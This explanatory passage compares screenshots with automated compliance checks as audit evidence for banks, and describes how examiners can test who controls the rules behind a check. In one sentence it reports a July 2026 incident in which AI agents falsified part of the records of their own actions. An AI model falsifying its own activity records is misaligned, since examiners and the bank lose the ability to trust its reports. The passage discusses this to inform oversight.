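An employee can photograph the wrong settings page by mistake, or deceive an auditor by correcting a setting five minutes before taking the screenshot and changing it back afterwards. Frequent automated checks at unpredictable times make both much harder. But people also catch mistakes that automated checks can miss. A compliance officer might have wondered why one employee approved 3,000 refusals in under two hours, but the automated check only recorded 3,000 passes.

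People still influence the evidence that an automated check produces. Someone wrote the rule, chose its threshold and decided which systems to connect. Someone can probably also switch off the check or mark a failure as an accepted exception. Automation moves human influence from the moment of collection to an earlier stage, where it is harder to see and affects every result. An employee who wants to mislead an examiner may be able to change one line of the rule instead of altering 3,000 records.

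Software can also falsify evidence without a person's help. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents falsified part of the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts. Ordinary compliance software has no motive to do this, but a bank that lets an AI agent both do the work and record it can't assume that the record is accurate.

Evidence that nobody has tampered with can still be irrelevant. Even a perfect record of the two-second approvals, for example, is evidence only that someone clicked.

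Automated evidence is usually better than a screenshot if the rule tests the right thing, the records are complete, and the bank has effective controls over the software. Under AS 1105, the reliability of a company's electronic information already depends on its controls. The examiner should therefore find out who can change a rule, and whether that includes the person responsible for passing the check. The examiner should also find out whether the tool keeps records of failed checks and exceptions as well as passes, because audit evidence includes information that contradicts the company's claims.

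The examiner can then test the check by putting revision 6 into a copy of the assistant and seeing whether the check fails. Testing all 43 checks in the *Governance-as-Code* study this way, at half an hour each, would take about 22 hours, longer than the 18-hour automated audit. The bank would have to repeat a test only when someone changed the rule or the system it reads, provided the bank kept a reliable record of those changes.
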